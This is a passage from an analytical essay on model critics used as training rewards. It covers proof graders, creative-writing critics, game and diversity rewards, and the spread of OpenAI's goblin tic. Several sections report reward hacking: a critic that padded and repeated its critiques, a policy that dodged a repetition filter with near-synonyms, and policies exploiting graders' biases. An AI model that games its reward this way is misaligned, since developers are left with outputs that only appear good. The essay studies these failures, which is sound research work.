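3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

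In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure.

Repetition helps when the critic misses a flaw by chance. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 16 independent critiques finds it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. But if the critic never recognises some kind of flaw, all 16 critiques miss it. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next critic learns from it as an example of a perfect proof.

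The training setup may make the critic and the policy more likely to share blind spots. In every round, the team trained the critic first and then used its parameters as the starting point for the policy. From the second round on, the critic started from a model that combined the skills of grading and writing proofs.

### Who graded the competition proofs

The competition results took far more computation than a single attempt. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and used these to write new versions. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the proof with the highest score.

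| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. Its marks are unofficial. The paper describes the graders only as "mathematical experts" and, for another benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, as "our experts". On the easier half of IMO-ProofBench, the model did better than the Google DeepMind system that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and it was competitive on the harder half.

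The expert grades are the best evidence that training improved the proofs themselves. The policy had trained against the critic, and the search then picked the proofs that the critic scored highest. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the critic, these proofs should have had many hidden errors. But the proofs that experts accepted had passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its attempt. The sample is small, at 24 problems.

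Some of the paper's other results have no such support. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high school league, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the final version of DeepSeek's own critic graded the proofs, which favours the only model trained to score well with it. The same critic measured the gains from repeated revision on problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. The paper also doesn't compare policies trained with and without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed to the results.

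### Model graders and expert graders

The paper gives no rate of agreement between its critic and the experts, so the closest independent evidence comes from studies of general models as graders. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had written some of them.

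The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs they failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the model graders, passed 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, so the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

A grader can have nearly the right pass rate and still be wrong about many proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other grader. It did so by rejecting 12.3% of the good proofs and passing 39.6% of the bad ones, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out:

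0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

Many of the errors were systematic, so a policy in training could exploit them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick gave combinatorics proofs scores that were 0.36 too high on average. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave complex analysis proofs scores that were about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalised proofs for skipping steps that specialists take for granted. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

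Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better rubrics won't fix this, because GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one. But the experts had graded only by the general rubric, so a model that followed the stricter one perfectly would have moved away from their grades. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much a good rubric can help.

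The newest study, from October 2026, used a finer scale. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the 48 results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement as

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two graders' marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

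A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 in the main comparison, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. DeepSeek's critic also works without a reference solution, though it had special training for the task.

Three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely were too generous, by 1.4 to 2.2 marks on average. A majority vote over 16 attempts barely helped. A more elaborate method had the model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair each one was. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63.

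Other studies are more favourable to model graders. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap open models a correct proof and a rubric for each problem and asked them to pass or fail 1,000 olympiad proofs. On a sample of 200, two of the three agreed with human verdicts about as well as the most expensive models did. When a proof passed only if all three models passed it, 85.5% of the passes were right, which still leaves about one in seven wrong.

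*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found that, on undergraduate proofs, the best model graders correlated with human grades at least as well as two human graders did with each other. The two people gave the same grade to only 32.3% of the 65 answers. This comparison favored the models, because they were compared with human grades that the researchers had reviewed and reconciled, which should contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt.

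Model graders can also be too harsh. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), teaching assistants agreed with each other on 87% of grades for the quality of student solutions, and with the model on 63% to 67%. The model often found the same mistake as the assistants but treated it as more serious. It sometimes took marks off because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. A policy rewarded by such a grader would learn to imitate the reference solution.

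Averaging several graders can hide large differences between them. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad problems and put its accuracy at 31%, 39%, 42% and 72%. Their average, 46%, almost matched the human expert's 47%. A developer who used only one of the four as a reward could have chosen a critic far stricter or far more lenient than the average.

### When a critic games its own training

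The graders in these studies didn't change, but DeepSeek trained its critic, and a critic in training can hack its reward just as a policy can. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen twice in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their critic reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. The usual reward is 1 if people preferred the same response and 0 if not.

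A critic choosing between only two options can often pick the right one for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on such choices. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses this weakness in a different kind of task.

Wang and colleagues added a reward for making the same points as a human critique. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the critic's text. If the human names two faults, a critic that lists ten faults, including those two, has a recall of 1, while a critic that lists two faults and matches one of them has a recall of only 0.5. During training, the critic learned to write many points, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

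The team switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the critic's points that are right. The critic with ten points then scores 0.33 and the one with two points 0.5. This worked at first, but late in long runs the critic began to repeat the same critique. Its output became extremely long and the reward for its critiques kept rising, while it got worse at choosing between responses. The team then told the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. In the PURE experiments, a script meant to catch repetition had failed because the policy switched to near-synonyms, which a language model should be better at spotting.

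With the hacks under control, the extra reward did help. By the paper's individual scores, accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for critiques. (The paper states the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match those scores.)

DeepSeek's reward encourages this kind of padding less because it doesn't count points. One real fault that justifies the score is enough for full marks. But the reward depends heavily on the meta-verifier, and models are not naturally good at that job. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked models whether each was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49.0%. When the models instead compared the main points with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 91.8% and 85.7%. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on expert grades, which should make it better than a model with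 only a prompt, but the meta-verifier had no human critique to compare with during automatic labelling.

Keeping such a checker up to date also matters. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed. Its accuracy declined as the critic's writing changed, but continued retraining kept it high.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof language removes the need for most of this judgement. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A false step such as 7 × 12 = 82 fails, no matter how well the surrounding text reads. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so code that contains it must earn no reward. People also have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one they wanted to prove.

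The hard part of formal proof is writing the code. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad but needed intensive computation. Seed-Prover later produced formal proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, the same number that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, since better informal reasoning can guide the search for a formal proof.

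Two OpenAI releases show the difference a formal check makes for new mathematics. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had Lean proofs with no "sorry" in them. Readers could therefore concentrate on the content and importance of the theorems.

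On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. At least 17 manuscripts therefore had problems, but one day of corrections doesn't show how many were faulty in total.

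The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major results and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed them. Reviewing such results usually takes months or years.

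For new theorems without a Lean proof, graders have no reference solution or marking scheme, and the models in the study by Ospanov and colleagues did worst under those conditions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote about an earlier set of research problems that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". A model critic can still save reviewers time by pointing to a possible sign error, because a mathematician can check that line. If the critic reports no errors, the mathematician has no specific line to check.

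## Rewarding creativity: associative thinking, stories and literary nonsense

Readers who disagree about a short story can't look for the line that fails, as graders of a proof can. A developer who wants a model to write better fiction must therefore base the reward on readers' opinions or on a critic that stands in for those readers.

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, used prompted critics to reward associative thinking, which means linking ideas that seem unrelated. They started from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's theory that less creative people have a few dominant associations with a concept, while creative people have many of similar strength and so reach more distant ideas. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could move a language model towards the second pattern, and whether this would help with code and charts as well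 as stories.

### Counting ideas

Singh and colleagues treat every association in a text as a small idea of its own. Graders, which are language models prompted with checklists, give the text four scores:

- Novelty is how unusual the combinations of concepts are.
- Fluency is the number of distinct associations.
- Flexibility is the range of categories they come from.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail the text gives them.

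The scales come from J. P. Guilford's work on divergent thinking, the ability to find many answers to an open question. A typical test asks people to list uses for a brick. Counting answers makes sense there because the task is to produce as many as possible, but adding a tenth metaphor to a story may make it worse.

The reward combines the four scores into one number. The team trained with three standard algorithms, including GRPO, for 100 iterations of 32 responses each. Training took about two and a half hours per model on eight high-end processors. The table shows each model's improvement over its own performance before training. The paper reports the code and chart results twice, and the table gives both figures where they differ.

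| Model | Stories | Code | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distill-7B | +12.1% | +8.3% or +7.9% | +9.5% |
| Phi-4-13B | +13.4% | +7.2% or +6.3% | +10.2% or +10.0% |
| Phi-3.5-instruct | +9.8% | −1.5% or −1.2% | +8.7% or +8.5% |

Stories improved most, and Phi-3.5 got worse at code. Singh and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards unusual associations can conflict with the precision programming needs.

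The code results are the most trustworthy, because test cases rather than a critic decided whether each program worked. Learning only to decorate its writing would not obviously help a policy pass more tests, so the gains of 6% to 8% for two of the models suggest that the training did something useful. They don't show that associative thinking was the cause, because the team did not train the same models on a different reward for comparison. Rahman and colleagues, who trained a mathematics policy on a critic's verdicts, included a run with random rewards to make this kind of comparison.

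The two sets of code figures differ by up to 0.9 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both show changes in the same direction, but if results vary this much between runs, the small loss for Phi-3.5 could be chance. The set-up also lists two small OpenAI models that have no results and leaves out Phi-3.5, which has results.

### What the human ratings can show

The main evidence that the reward measures creativity is its correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of a sample of stories. The human ratings therefore account for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the reward. The other 39% is bias, noise or inconsistency among the raters, and a policy can exploit the bias.

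People annotated 50 samples, and the team revised the checklists until the graders' scores fitted human judgements. The paper doesn't report how many stories the 0.78 correlation was based on, or whether they were separate from those 50. If it was based on 50 stories, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.87, and if they were the same 50, even that range would be too favourable.

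The correlation is also limited to the stories people rated. If the policy rarely pads its stories before training, a grader that overrates padding would still agree well with people. The following example, with invented text and scores, shows why a policy might start to pad.

The first version of a story contains the sentence "After the funeral my mother stopped the kitchen clock at the hour he used to come home." The second version keeps it and adds the sentence "The clock was a tomb, a coffin, a withered wreath and a snuffed candle, for each of these, like the clock, marks a life that has ended."

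| Score out of 10 | First version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6 | 5 |
| Fluency | 2 | 7 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 3 |
| Elaboration | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 14 | 22 |

The padded version has five associations instead of one and explains them at length, so fluency and elaboration rise. Flexibility stays where it was because every addition comes from funerals, and novelty drops a little because the comparisons are stale. The sum still rises by more than half, although the addition spells out what the first version left to the reader. In a GRPO group of stories like the first, the padded one would get by far the strongest push upwards. (Responses lengthen under checklist rewards too, for a similar reason.)

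Singh and colleagues neither demonstrate nor rule out reward hacking of this kind. They report that reward and task performance peaked at about the same point in training, which is evidence against the two diverging as sharply as they did in the PURE runs. But for stories and charts, a model also scored the task performance. They also noticed occasional losses of fluency and factual accuracy, mostly in code, and they list the circularity of training and testing with similar models as a limitation. A blind comparison by readers of stories from before and after training could have settled the question.

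### How far critics agree with readers

The evaluator for the stories came from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. An earlier version was already in use in 2025. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and a critic must pick the story with more votes.

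Votes depend on more than quality, so the team filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least ten votes, and the vote counts in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winning story also had to be the one posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. They prepared 43,827 older pairs in the same way for training critics.

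| Critic | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| Best trained critic that gives reasons first | 72% |
| Best trained critics that give only a score or a choice | 78% |

Guessing would score 50%. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The votes partly reflect humour, timing and the taste of one forum, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves, the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline.

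The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Small critics trained on far larger but less carefully filtered sets levelled off at 65% or 70%. Without balancing for length, the critic strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs, so using it as a reward would have encouraged padding.

Asking the critic to reason first lowered its agreement with readers, whereas written reasons made Rahman and colleagues' mathematics critic a better source of reward. Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of narratives. Alternatively, the reasons may have been poor, because the critics learned to reason from examples written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70.2% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

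People wrote all of these stories, but a critic used as a reward scores stories written by a model. To test that case, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked them with the best trained critic. They then showed 46 people the top and bottom story for each prompt. The participants chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

This is only weak evidence that the critic generalises to new stories, though Fein and colleagues take it as confirmation. The critic's best and worst out of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, yet readers preferred the story it ranked worst in more than four comparisons out of ten. The same critic scored between 47% and 54% on four other writing benchmarks and 67% on a fifth. Those benchmarks mostly contain text by language models and edited drafts. Training against the critic would therefore reward many differences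 between model-written stories that readers don't notice or don't like. The story gains of 10% to 13% in the associative-thinking experiment come from an evaluator released with this benchmark, so they provide little evidence of what readers would think.

Expert readers are even harder to predict. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used 48 stories on which three experts had each answered yes-or-no questions about originality and flexibility. They gave GPT-5 one example of an expert's judgement and asked it to predict that expert's other answers. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the real answers, and it found 26% of the cases in which the expert had said yes.

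The team's own critics, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 after training on the experts' answers. These figures need some caution because the method relies on a score for how much an expert's written explanation changes the critic's prediction. An explanation usually reveals the expert's verdict, and the paper doesn't make clear how to compute the score for a new story that no expert has explained. The paper also states that GPT-5 was almost always wrong when it predicted a yes, but its table shows that GPT-5 was right in 57% of those cases, while the trained critics were right in about half of theirs.

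### Nonsense with high marks

Agreement figures like these come from text written in earnest. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, instead looked for text that a critic would overrate. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (March 2026), an AFP report, he began with a few plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and words for body parts, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

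The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One of the most extreme versions got a high rating and begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig also added nonsense to arguments he asked the models to assess, and it changed their assessments, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

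This phrase would probably score well on the scales for associative thinking, though nobody has reported running those graders on it. Its words rarely occur together, which would raise its novelty score. It also contains several associations in six words, drawn from myth, medicine and computing, so it would score high on fluency and flexibility. Singh and colleagues intend an association to count only if it is relevant, but they don't score relevance separately. If a developer divided the number of associations by the length of the text to try to stop padding, the score would favour this kind of writing even more.

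Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it, and it covers only one company's models. The AFP report gives neither average ratings nor the wording of his requests, so the size of the effect is unclear. His finding that these models gave high marks to text with almost no meaning is simple enough for others to check.

Heilig has suggested that OpenAI optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, rather than text that people find coherent. That would be reward hacking on a large scale, but ratings of test phrases can't show how a company trained its model. Models might also have learned to rate dense, allusive prose highly from ordinary text, where critics and blurbs tend to praise it. Comparing versions of one model trained with and without model-written ratings would help to decide between these explanations, but only OpenAI could do this.

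Another of his inferences is equally uncertain. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. The phrases were public by then, so the model could also have learned them from its training data.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that the effect can "short circuit" a model's rational judgement but that people may not be so different. He expects blind spots in almost any form of intelligence. He also warned that processes with little human oversight, such as journals' use of language models to review submissions, are open to exploitation.

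People sometimes admire writing they can't follow, but a pretentious phrase that impresses one reader will annoy another. A single critic used as the source of reward has the same weakness every time, so a habit of style can spread quickly, as creature metaphors did in OpenAI's models. Heilig told AFP that his tests also showed such effects passing from one version to the next when models judge each other's work.

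### Which edits lower a literary score

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, studied the same question by damaging good prose to see what a critic would miss. He rewrote passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell in six ways each. Two reasoning models then scored every version out of 10, DeepSeek R1 five times and Qwen's QwQ once.

| What the edit did | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
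|---|---|---|
| Replaced literary words with common ones | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Removed images and sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Broke the rhythm into uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Made the voice neutral and generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simplified the sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

On average, both models were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary, but the effects varied widely between writers. With DeepSeek R1, a generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while simpler structure lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2.

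The vocabulary result also shows a limit of written critiques. In a separate test on 30 texts, DeepSeek R1's reasoning often included praise for precise word choice in the best ones. A developer reading those critiques would conclude that vocabulary strongly affected the score, even though changing it made little difference.

However, some edits changed more of the text than others. *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom", and the vocabulary edit changed "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger". The voice edit replaced almost the entire passage, including most of its vocabulary. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much Moëll rewrote. The categories also overlap, since breaking up sentences changes both rhythm and structure.

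DeepSeek R1's scores may also reflect the fame of a text or its author. In the test on 30 texts, the model named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages. Moëll also wrote imitations of five authors on new subjects, which averaged 7.8, while the originals averaged 9.3. He points out that the imitations really are worse, so this gap can't measure the effect of recognition. He argues that a model scoring on reputation alone would not have marked the damaged versions down so heavily. But that holds only if the model still recognised them. *Beloved* is easy to identify with two words changed, but not when it is reduced to "The house was bad. It had bad feelings". The edits that lowered the scores most may have done so partly by hiding the author.

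The two studies' results on vocabulary seem to conflict. Heilig raised scores by adding exotic words to plain prose, while Moëll barely lowered them by removing literary words from famous prose. But they tested different models, and Heilig's nonsense also changed the imagery and grammar. Moëll's passages may also have kept most of their marks because they are famous, whereas Heilig started with an anonymous sentence about a man in the rain. We don't know from either study how human readers would have scored the same edits, so neither can show whether the models' sensitivities are mistakes.

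### Giving the model's opinion a small weight

If a model judges creativity this unreliably, a developer can give its ratings less weight in the reward. In *CreativeGame*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that writes small browser games and improves them over several versions. They had found that models tend to rate a game 7 out of 10 whatever its quality, so a rise from 7 to 8 is almost no evidence of improvement. They also feared that optimising these ratings would produce games that only sound creative.

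Their reward depends mainly on a game's mechanics, the rules that determine what players can do and what happens when they do it:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The game contains the mechanics in its plan | +0.20 |
| Its mechanics differ from those of the previous version | +0.25 |
| Its mechanics are new compared with an archive of 774 | +0.20 |
| A model's rating of its creativity | +0.15 |
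| It runs without technical faults | +0.10 |
| Only its appearance has changed | −0.15 |
| Basic functions are missing | −0.10 |

The system converts the model's rating to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (rating − 3)/7. An extra rating point adds only 0.15/7, or about 0.02, to the reward. The system halves the whole reward if the game fails to run in a test, and a separate check cuts the reward to a quarter if the game seems barely playable.

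Suppose two games, with invented scores, each earn 0.39 for their mechanics and no penalties. The first gets the usual 7 for creativity and 0.9 for running well:

0.39 + 0.15 × 4/7 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.57

The second gets a perfect 10 for creativity but crashes, and earns 0.4 for technical quality:

0.5 × (0.39 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.4) = 0.29

The perfect rating adds about 0.06 and the failed test takes away 0.29. Because the test multiplies the total, no amount of apparent creativity can make up for a game that doesn't run. (Multiplying has an odd effect when the penalties outweigh everything else. A game with a reward of −0.10 moves up to −0.05 by crashing.)

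The test executes the code only in an optional check in a real browser, so Ma and colleagues' claim that a policy cannot game the test because it executes the actual code holds only when that check is run. The check that always runs inspects the code without executing it, for such things as balanced brackets, a working game loop and a response to the player's input. Code could pass all of that and still draw an empty screen. Model judgement may also affect the more heavily weighted components, since a language model carries out the evaluation stage in which the system compares planned and finished mechanics.

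Nor has anyone put the design under the pressure that broke the step critics. The reward doesn't update a model's parameters. It updates the value of items in a memory store that later attempts draw on, by the rule

new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × reward

and the system makes at most three attempts per version. The finished games average about 7 out of 10 for creativity, the score that models give by default, and the team has not compared its scores with people's.

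The saved versions show changes to the rules as well as the graphics. In one series based on *Flappy Bird*, passing a gate cleanly alters later gates. A critic that only judged how creative a game sounded might not reward that change. But the team chose which examples to present, and there is no run with a different reward to compare them with.

### Rewarding rarity only among right answers

In mathematics, an answer check can serve the same purpose as the running test for games. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to encourage variety in problem solving. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a policy repeat one or two methods. The policy's first attempt at a problem improves, but further attempts help less because they all fail in the same way.

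Their method has the policy write eight solutions to each problem. A script checks the answers, and a larger model from the same family sorts the solutions into groups by strategy, ignoring differences of wording or algebra. For the equation *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong together however they lay out the working, and one that factors the left side into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) belongs elsewhere. The advantage of a solution is

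A = (1 / *f* ^α) × ordinary GRPO advantage

where *f* is the number of solutions in its strategy group and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much rarity matters. With α = 0 rarity has no effect. The table works through an invented set of eight solutions to the equation with α = 1. Six are right, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.433.

| Solution | Number of solutions | Size of strategy group | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with rarity |
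|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula, right | 5 | 6 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Factoring, right | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Quadratic formula, wrong | 1 | 6 | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| Unusual method, wrong | 1 | 1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The solution by factoring now gets six times the advantage of each solution by formula. The unusual method that fails gets the full penalty, so being unusual isn't enough to get a reward. The weight 1/*f* ^α is always positive, so the critic can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. A wrong answer would still get a penalty even if the critic sorted the solutions at random.

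That protection depends entirely on the answer check, which passes a lucky guess or an unsound shortcut if it reaches the right answer. Such a solution may well be the only one of its kind in the group, and it would then get the largest push. The formula also reduces the penalty for common mistakes, as the third row of the table shows. Like ordinary GRPO, the method has no effect when all eight solutions are right, so it can't add variety on problems the policy already solves every time.

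A policy could also make one strategy look like several. If the critic put the six right solutions in separate groups, each would keep the full +0.58. This would defeat the method's purpose, though the method would still reward only right answers.

Hu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right and averaged it over all values of *k* up to 64. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

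| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

On AIME problems, ordinary training lowered the model's score on this measure, but adding the rarity reward raised it above its original level. The gains in physics and medicine were small. With this number of attempts, two other models also scored highest on the physics and Humanity's Last Exam problems when trained with the rarity reward, usually by small margins.

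To check that the policy had found different methods, the team collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted how many of the known methods appeared among 32 attempts. The trained policy found as many as the untrained model on 16 problems and more on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. The comparison leaves out the policy trained with ordinary GRPO, so it can't show how much of the difference came from rewarding rarity. The answer checks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the critic that grouped the strategies.

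Stories have no correct answer to check before adding the rarity bonus. Hu and colleagues cite DARLING, a method that combines a quality score with a diversity score. Li and colleagues, who developed it, report gains in creative writing as well as mathematics. For a story, the quality score has to come from people or from a critic. If the critic gives a high score to a phrase like Heilig's, the rarity bonus will raise its reward further, because few other responses will resemble it.

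## Small habits of style that a reward multiplies: OpenAI's goblins and planted biases

A reward can favour something as small as a single word. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality.

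*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate. It cites a comparison of human and model-written scientific abstracts that suggests training on people's preferences is a plausible cause of overused words, but doesn't establish the mechanism. Outsiders can count words in a model's output but can't inspect the rewards that shaped it, whereas OpenAI could do both.

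### From a complaint to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

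With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the habit became much more noticeable. It was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This personality wrote 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

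(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt alone might produce goblins, so OpenAI tested whether the reward favored them too. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

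Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that goblin responses scored higher because some tasks call for goblins. But a response with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the effect of the word from that of the playfulness by replacing only the creature word and scoring the response again, but it doesn't report such a test or say how much higher the scores were.

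OpenAI also does not describe how it built the reward. Mother Jones mentions rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not. The reward may have come from a prompted language model, a model trained on people's choices or something else, so a critic's bias is a likely but unconfirmed origin of the goblins. No outside researcher has checked the investigation.

### How the habit left the personality

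OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions under the prompt tripled from 2% to 6% of responses, mentions elsewhere might triple from 0.03% to 0.09%. The second increase is much smaller in percentage points, but it applies to the 97.5% of responses written without the prompt.

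The habit could then pass to later models. Developers often use a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts. If the reward has made goblins more common, some of those examples mention goblins, and the next model starts out with the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

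GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. The contaminated data could explain the rise, but OpenAI did not train a copy of GPT-5.5 without that data, so we don't know how much of the rise it caused.

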